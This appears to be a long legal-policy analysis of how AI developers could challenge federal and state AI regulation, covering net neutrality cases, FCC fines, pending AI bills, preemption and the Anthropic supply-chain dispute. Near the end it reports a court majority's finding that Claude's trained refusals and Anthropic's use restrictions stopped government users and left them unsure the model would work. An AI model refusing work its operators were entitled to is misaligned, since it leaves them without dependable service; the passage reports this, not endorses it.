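Telecoms companies have used all four attacks, and their longest fight was over net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, tried to impose it under a statute that divides services into two categories. A "telecommunications service" carries what customers send without changing it, and the FCC can make its provider serve everyone on fair terms, as a common carrier. An "information service" lets customers store, retrieve or process information, and the FCC may not treat its provider as a common carrier. Broadband has features of both.

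| FCC decision | How it classified broadband | Court ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010: bans blocking and unreasonable discrimination | Information service | *Verizon v. FCC*, D.C. Circuit, 2014 | Both bans fall; a disclosure rule survives |
| 2015: restores and strengthens the rules | Telecommunications service | *USTelecom v. FCC*, D.C. Circuit, 2016 | Rules survive |
| 2017: repeals most of them | Information service | *Mozilla v. FCC*, D.C. Circuit, 2019 | Repeal survives, but the FCC cannot forbid all state net neutrality laws |
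| 2024: restores them | Telecommunications service | *In re MCP No. 185*, Sixth Circuit, 2025 | Rules fall |

In 2010, the FCC tried to impose its broadband rules without the classification needed to support them. In *Verizon*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the FCC had some power over broadband. But it struck down the two bans because they treated providers as common carriers while the FCC still classified broadband as an information service. The FCC could more or less see from the ruling how to repair its rules, and it reclassified broadband in 2015.

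The carriers sued again and lost. Under *Chevron*, the court asked only whether the new classification was reasonable, and two of the three judges thought it was. After the 2016 election, a new majority at the FCC repealed the rules, as the carriers had wanted. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then sued with other companies, advocacy groups and more than twenty states. The same court deferred to the FCC again, although the FCC had adopted the opposite reading.

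The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* two months after the FCC reversed its position again in 2024. The Sixth Circuit, assigned the case by lottery, suspended the new rules before they took effect. It then interpreted the statute for itself, concluded that broadband is an information service, and struck down the rules on 2 January 2025.

Over 14 years, the FCC reversed its classification three times and courts ruled on four of its orders, while Congress did not change the relevant definitions. Federal bans on blocking were in force for only about five of those years, from November 2011 to January 2014 and from June 2015 to June 2018. Lawsuits explain only part of the time without a ban, since an election ended the longer period.

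The 2025 ruling is more durable than the earlier ones. Under *Chevron*, a company that lost could wait for a friendlier president, and so could its opponents. Now that judges settle what a statute means, a future FCC that reclassified broadband would probably lose in court, so supporters of net neutrality need Congress to act. An AI developer that wins a ruling on the meaning of an old statute could also expect to keep its victory after the next election.

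### Freed from the FCC, bound by California

The carriers' success against federal rules exposed them to state regulation. California passed a net neutrality law in 2018, and trade associations including ACA Connects, which represents smaller cable companies, argued that the FCC's decision to deregulate broadband overrode the state law. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. The FCC had given up its power to impose net neutrality when it classified broadband as an information service, and the court held that an agency without power to regulate cannot stop a state from doing so. The associations dropped their suit a few months later.

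AI developers could end up in the same position. If a developer proves that no federal agency has power over its models, it will find it harder to argue that a federal agency has displaced state law. Whether winning is worthwhile depends on which states regulate and how strictly. California alone is too large a market for most developers to leave.

### The location data fines

The carriers have also challenged the FCC's power to punish. In April 2024, the agency fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of nearly $200 million for selling access to their customers' locations without making sure the customers had agreed. A Missouri sheriff had used a service with such access to track people without legal authority.

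The FCC decided these cases itself, as the SEC had done with Jarkesy. But if a company refuses to pay an FCC fine, the Justice Department must sue to collect it, and the company gets a jury. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit still cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine. It thought that a jury trial came too late if the agency had already found the company guilty, and noted that AT&T could not start such a trial itself. The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's $47 million fine, and the D.C. Circuit upheld fines totaling $92 million on T-Mobile and Sprint, which had merged. Both courts reasoned that the carriers had given up their chance of a jury by paying.

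In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases. The main question is whether an FCC fine punishes a company even before anyone can force it to pay. The government can describe an unpaid fine as little more than an accusation. The carriers can answer that an official finding of guilt damages their reputation, and that few regulated companies would dare to ignore a fine from their regulator. Congress can avoid this dispute for AI by requiring the regulator to prove a violation in court before imposing any penalty.

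### An AI regulator that stretches an old statute

No statute plainly lets a federal agency approve or forbid AI models in general, so officials who want that power have to look for it in older laws. President Joe Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

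If the Commerce Department used the same Act to make developers get approval before releasing a model, a developer would first argue that the text doesn't support it. The Act lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence, which covers a duty to report a training run reasonably well but not a duty to wait for permission. The government could cite its wider power to allocate materials and services, but it would have to convince a judge that keeping a model off the market is a way of allocating it.

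The major questions doctrine would probably settle the dispute in the developer's favor, because the government would be using a 1950 law about military supply to license one of the largest industries in the country. The developer could also point to every AI licensing bill that Congress has considered and not passed. The Supreme Court gave weight to similar history in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), when it held that the Food and Drug Administration had no power to regulate tobacco. Congress did not grant that power until 2009, 13 years after the agency first claimed it.

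The government's best reply is that the regulation concerns national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that field. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a law on international emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of them relied on the doctrine, and the other three found an ordinary reading of the statute sufficient. A president who claims power to license AI under an emergency statute should expect similar doubts.

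The other two challenges would matter less. If the department skipped the comment period, it would have to show a real emergency. If it lost, it could start again and follow the full procedure. The jury argument would be useless because violating the Defense Production Act is a crime, which already requires a trial. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but violators can also be imprisoned for up to a year.

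The government has so far avoided most of these problems by asking instead of ordering. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of advanced models (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI reportedly received permission for a broad launch on 8 July. A developer that agrees to such a request has little to challenge, because courts generally review only an agency's final, binding decisions. That would change if officials tried to enforce a request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that was penalised for ignoring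 the deadline could demand to know which statute allows the penalty.

### A regulator created by Congress

Congress could defeat most of these objections by writing the power into law. Three bills before it in late 2026 would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let a judge decide whether to block a model.

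| Proposal | Who can block a model | What they must show | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Can cancel a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | The developer needs approval before release | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless Congress provides otherwise |
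| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, a serious and immediate one | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless Congress provides otherwise |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A detailed case that the model poses a risk | Decides every question itself |

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but experts disagree about how much. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model, and a court would probably accept a well-explained decision. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes, not the evaluation of evidence. Under the MONITOR Act, the model could not be released until the regulator was satisfied.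 Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge and would presumably lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules on court review. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger is too urgent to give one. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing inside the department, which must decide within another thirty days. A final order requires written findings and lasts for 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it based on new findings.

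Courts may not review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except for claims that the emergency powers or the Secretary's authority violate the Constitution. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire, the developer could lose up to 45 days of sales without a judge deciding whether the order was lawful under the Act. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a developer that accepted the law as constitutional but argued that one order violated its right to free speech. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so they might well hear such a claim.

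After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal trial court in Washington. That court must set a timetable within ten days, but it may suspend the order only if it "determines" that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. This looks stricter than the test for a preliminary injunction, where the developer need only show that it will probably win on the law.

Under *Loper Bright*, developers could still dispute what the bill means by an imminent catastrophic risk, and a judge would decide the question without deferring to the Secretary. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk, much as California's SB 53 does, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the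 word "imminent" almost meaningless in a section on emergency orders. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating whether the disaster itself must be imminent.

A more serious weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator can raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator could not extend the law to them, and a developer that challenged an attempt to do so would almost certainly win. The regulator must also write its main rules within 180 days. That deadline makes it easier to overlook an important public comment, and agencies lose arbitrary-and-capricious cases over such mistakes.

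The drafters have mostly avoided the FCC's problem with penalties. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, but the attorney general would have to sue for the money, and defendants in such suits normally have a right to a jury on whether they broke the law. The developer could not use that trial to dispute the final order's validity. It might complain, as AT&T did, that the important decision was made before the case reached a jury, but its complaint would be weaker than AT&T's because the order is meant to prevent harm rather than punish, and the developer could already have challenged it in court.

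The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would make delay a problem for the developer instead of the government. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A company challenging an ordinary rule can ask a judge to suspend it and, if the judge agrees, carry on with its business. But if a regulator refuses a licence, suspending the refusal doesn't grant the licence. A court that finds the regulator's reasons inadequate will usually send the application back to be reconsidered. If the regulator hasn't made a decision, the developer can only ask the court to order one. New models appear every few weeks, so a model could be obsolete by the time its developer wins the case.

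The SAFE AI Act would give the regulator the widest powers. Its sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" and emergency authority to stop dangerous models in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could make developers set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. An agency that claimed such a power under a vague statute would be easy to challenge under the major questions doctrine, so the drafters were wise to state the power explicitly. Developers could still argue that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a law on that ground since 1935 and rejected the argument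 again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not block a model by itself, so developers would have much less agency power to challenge. The department would have to petition a court, which would decide "without deference" to it or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

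One can reasonably argue that the government should have to go to court first. The Federal Trade Commission already must ask a judge for an injunction to stop a merger before its own proceedings end, and a president would find it harder to use a judge than an agency against a company he dislikes. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience of "a capricious executive branch". But unlike a merger, a dangerous model may already be in use while lawyers argue. The FRONTIER Act's sequence, in which the Secretary acts first and must justify the order soon afterwards, suits emergencies better. Its weak point is the 45 days without ordinary court review. Congress could let a judge review provisional orders within a week or so, with the orders staying in force during the review.

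The July FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to do so another way, such as through the Defense Production Act, and would no longer need the major questions doctrine to win.

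## Using federal power against state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most of the rules developers object to come from the states. A developer can challenge a state rule by arguing that the subject is a federal matter, even if the rule does not violate its speech or property rights. It can rely on preemption, which requires a federal law that displaces the state's, or on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits the states even where Congress has not acted. President Trump adopted both arguments in a December 2025 executive order and told the Justice Department to raise them in court.

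### Three kinds of preemption

The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Courts recognise three ways in which it can displace a state law.

| Kind | When the state law gives way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Congress says so in a statute | The airline law of 1978 bars states from regulating fares, routes and services |
| Field | Congress regulates a subject so fully that it leaves the states no room | The registration of foreigners, in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) |
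| Conflict | Nobody can obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one | *Geier v. American Honda* (2000): a suit faulting a car for lacking an airbag clashed with a federal rule that let carmakers choose among safety devices |

Each kind of preemption requires a federal statute or a valid regulation made under one. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the priorities and preferences of federal officials are not enough to preempt state law. A state law also does not conflict with a federal one just because it is stricter, since a company can usually obey both by following the stricter rule.

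Express preemption is the most valuable kind for an industry, as tobacco companies found. A 1969 federal law stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising for reasons of "smoking and health". It also strengthened the warning on packets and banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio. When Massachusetts banned outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds three decades later, the Supreme Court held in *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001) that the 1969 law displaced the ban for cigarettes. An AI developer that accepts modest federal duties in return for a broad preemption clause could be making a similar bargain.

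### What Executive Order 14365 can do

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It did not displace any state law by itself. The law firm BakerHostetler points out in *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* that state laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Another firm, Baker Botts, compared the order with the federal rules on airlines and car emissions. The order shares their aim of a single national standard, but Congress chose to override the states in those industries.

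The order instead told officials to find or create federal law that could override state AI laws. The attorney general had to set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Tech Policy Press lists further instructions to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But no statute clearly gives the FCC power over AI models, and without it the FCC probably can't override the states, as the carriers found with California's net neutrality law.

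The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs", and it proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC's theory is that a company may deceive consumers by steering a model's answers away from what those consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado's legislature had already repealed the relevant provision, as Stateline reported.

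A deeper problem with the theory is that a developer can tell users it adjusts some answers to comply with state law. It is then hard to see whom it has deceived, so it can obey both governments. The FTC's statement is also guidance, which does not bind companies as a regulation would. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages under Vermont law against a drug's maker for a musician who had lost an arm after an injection. The Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that such suits obstructed its work, partly because the agency had never invited comments on it. The FTC did invite comments, which removes that objection but doesn't turn its statement into law. In its comment, the EFF (2026) argued that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone.

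### Fifty states and one model

Developers can invoke the dormant Commerce Clause without a federal statute, so it is the natural argument for an industry that Congress hasn't regulated. It almost always defeats a state law that favours local businesses over outsiders. But state AI laws usually treat a developer in San Francisco like one in Seattle, so developers must usually rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts strike down an even-handed law only if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

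*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that harder to show. California voters had banned the sale of pork from any farm, inside or outside the state, that kept breeding pigs in very small pens. California raises hardly any pigs, so farmers elsewhere would bear nearly all the cost of changing pens. The producers argued that the law in effect governed the whole country, because packers cut up each pig and sell the parts in many states. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. It also dismissed the claim under *Pike*, by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a company that chooses to sell in many states must normally obey the laws of each.

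The votes are more favorable to developers than the result suggests. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on trade. Justice Barrett was one of them, but she voted against the producers because she didn't think a judge could weigh their costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. She would otherwise have let the claim continue. A court might find it easier to weigh an AI law's costs against its benefits if the law is meant to prevent fraud, for example, since fraud losses are also measured in dollars.

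A developer's best reply to *Ross* is that it trains one model for all states. Pork producers could raise some pigs separately for California, at extra cost. But if California required developers to remove certain material before training, people in Texas would get the altered model too, unless the developer paid for a second training run, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If another state required the same material to stay in, no single model could comply with both laws. The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). It struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and drivers would have had to change them on the way.

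This reply works best against rules about training, and the main state laws contain few of those. A developer can publish one safety plan or one summary of its training data for the whole country. Limits on what a model may produce are also easier to apply in a single state, because a company can filter requests from Minnesota, for example, without retraining the model, though some users will disguise their location. A developer that objects to a patchwork of state laws will therefore have a weak case until it can name two that it can't obey with the same model, or show that separate versions would be ruinously expensive. It would have a better case against a state that tried to regulate a model nobody offers there, since the majority in *Ross* distinguished laws that directly govern transactions with no connection to the state.

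### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Its preemption clause bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with this rule. The statute can protect a social network that hosts a fake video made by a user. A developer whose model made the video has a much weaker defence, because the statute defines anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider.

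The developer can answer that the user supplied the idea. That is plausible when a chatbot repeats text from a user or a website, but much less so when someone types ten words and the model writes a page of false accusations that the user never supplied. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on Google's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond what section 230 protects. This was only a remark during oral argument, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting the statute.

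Section 230 may not protect even companies that host other people's material. Musk's social media company X used it to challenge Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed that claim but left the free speech claim undecided, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In Minnesota's suit against TikTok, a state judge held that section 230 did not bar claims about how the app's features are "designed to facilitate known harm", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). A state could use the same reasoning to defend a law that regulates a chatbot's design.

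### When the federal government sues

The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to argue that state AI laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", are preempted by federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The attorney general or a designee chairs the task force, and its members include lawyers from the office that represents the government in the Supreme Court.

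By early December 2026, the Justice Department had apparently not started its own case against a state AI law, but it had taken part in two of xAI's. In April it moved to join the Colorado suit, alleging a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by the law (Justice Department, 2026). Jenner & Block noticed that the department's announcement didn't mention the task force.

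On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in *X.AI v. Ellison*. Such a statement lets the government give its views without becoming a party to the case. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend Minnesota's nudification ban, as Constantin reported. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department invoked Trump's order and warned that excessive state rules could harm national and economic security. It also objected that the ban, unlike federal law on intimate images, would cover an artificial picture of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool".

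That objection may help xAI show that the ban restricts too much speech. It does little to show that federal law preempts the ban, because a developer can obey federal law and still block the swimming pool picture. The choice of case is also odd, because the White House had said it wouldn't target state laws that protect consumers and children. No court has endorsed the department's arguments. Judge Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News (2026), and the appeals court's unexplained injunction did not settle them.

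The government would bring real advantages to a suit of its own:

- **Standing.** A company may fail to show it, as X did when it asked for an early ruling against Minnesota's deepfake law, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. The United States is injured whenever a state obstructs a valid federal law, so it need not wait for a developer to be at risk.
- **Reach.** States have no immunity from suits by the United States, which can name the state itself as defendant. After *Trump v. CASA*, a company can generally win protection only for itself. An injunction that fully protects the federal government's interest may have to stop enforcement against everyone.
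- **Resources.** The department doesn't need a company to pay for the case or put up with the publicity.
- **Claims.** Some federal laws can be enforced only by the government. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Supreme Court would not let care providers sue Idaho for paying them less than federal law required, partly because Congress had left enforcement to a federal official. Private companies can't sue under the FTC Act either.

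The federal government is less able than companies to challenge state AI laws on free speech grounds. It has no free speech rights of its own, and in *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980) the Third Circuit held that the attorney general cannot sue to protect other people's constitutional rights without authority from Congress. Free speech is often a developer's best claim, so this limit may be one reason the Justice Department has so far supported xAI's suits instead of starting its own. Relying on the department is also risky for a company because a new administration can drop the case or change sides after an election.

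The department's work on AI now goes beyond opposing state AI laws. In November 2026 it created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement over the misuse of AI, Dille reported for Government Executive.

### What Congress and the states have done

Congress could end most of these disputes with a preemption clause, but it has repeatedly failed to pass one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but had failed by early December. Trump signed his order the following week.

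In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that offered the states' supporters more in return for limiting state laws. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Leading members of both parties criticised it severely, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By early December Congress still had not enacted a general override of state AI laws.

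Trump's threat has probably had some effect on what governors will sign, but states have kept legislating. According to the same report, legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including in Republican-run states, and a growing number of states restrict how chatbots may deal with children. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill that builds on the California and New York laws and goes further, requiring developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies.

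### One national rule or many

The best argument for a national rule is that a dangerous model can hurt people far from the state that regulated it badly. A federal regulator could also use classified information and hire specialists whom few states could afford. And if developers build every model to satisfy the strictest large state, legislators in a state like California in effect decide for people elsewhere who can't vote them out. The administration puts more weight on the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, especially for start-ups. That argument is weaker against laws on catastrophic risk. The main duties in California's SB 53, for instance, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

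One argument for leaving room to the states is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. States can also learn from one another, as Illinois did from California, and a mistake in one state's law is easier to correct than a mistake in a federal statute. Colorado, for example, replaced its discrimination rules within about two years of passing them. Many state officials would also welcome federal action. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

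The strongest objection to state rules concerns training, so it makes sense for Congress to take over that subject, provided it replaces the state laws with federal duties. States would still regulate how people use models, such as in hiring or in conversations with children, where making local versions costs less. The June draft came close to this division, but its wording would have led to new lawsuits. A developer could argue that California's training data law targets "the development of AI models", and California could answer that the law only requires developers to inform consumers about a finished product. Congress could avoid that dispute by listing the kinds of state law it wants to override.

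## When the government punishes or commandeers a supplier

The Trump administration has supported xAI against the states but fought another American developer, Anthropic, in court. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. It passed no new law, because it was acting partly as a customer.

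### Refusing to buy, setting terms and punishing

A government is almost always free not to buy a product. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private buyer, can choose its suppliers and its terms. Competitive bidding laws limit that freedom, but a supplier normally has no right to the government's business.

The government can also set conditions, provided they concern what it is paying for. Congress once funded groups fighting AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down that condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency that buys a model can probably specify how its own copy must answer political questions, but it can't make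 the developer change the version everyone else uses.

Punishment goes beyond the contract, for example by publicly calling a company a danger or stopping others from dealing with it. To punish a company, the government needs authority from a statute, must usually give the company notice and a chance to reply, and may not act because of the company's speech. But a harsh measure isn't always a punishment. In 2017, Congress barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2018, because Congress had good reason to protect federal computers and the company could still sell to other customers.

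### Retaliation for speech

Even refusing to buy from a supplier can be illegal if the government does it to punish criticism. The rule began with public employees. An Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing to a newspaper to criticize how the board raised and spent money. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for him and told judges to weigh an employee's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently.

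*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended that protection to contractors. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that he could sue even though he had no right to keep the contract. Judges must apply the *Pickering* balance, which gives the government more leeway as a customer than as a regulator of the public.

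Officials can also retaliate through other companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such pressure would violate the First Amendment if the allegations were true.

In all these cases, the company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. This is hard to settle when a company both refuses a contract term and criticises it in public, as Anthropic did.

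### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department still gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

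That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

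Both sides aired the dispute in public. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from sensitive computer systems, or use the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs it.

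Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government then acted in three steps:

- **27 February, 3:47 pm:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out.
- **About an hour later:** Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, which on its face included business unrelated to defence.
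- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation.

The designation relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from about 2010 and covers the department's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires companies to file challenges directly in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

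### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. The government had argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, because Anthropic was also discussing how far the government should use advanced AI, which is plainly a public matter. She thought that the *Pickering* balance did not apply, since the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it did.

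Her main evidence of retaliation came from the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the department's only risk analysis, a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions, by contrast, had been in place for two years, and no one in the department had recorded a security concern. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

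Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering secret interference, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, which many software suppliers could also do.

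The department also made procedural mistakes. Section 3252 requires it to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but it did not discuss any in its letters to Congress. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was the official negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

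On due process, Lin relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a company is entitled to a hearing if the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Damage to reputation alone is not enough. The government had done both to Anthropic without warning. Given a chance to reply, the company could have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of how it supplies its models.

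Anthropic lost one claim. It argued, as the steel companies had against Truman, that the president had no authority to issue his order. Lin said the company had not shown that he lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using a product. She also said repeatedly that the department was free to choose another AI supplier, so her ruling does not require it to buy anything from Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

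The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges accepted that Anthropic's financial losses were irreparable because the company could not recover them from the government. But they gave more weight to the harm of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor" during a war.

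On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 act is worded more broadly than section 3252. As quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this depends on what Anthropic does and does not require a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it.

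The majority thought the department had ample evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its restrictions had stopped government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

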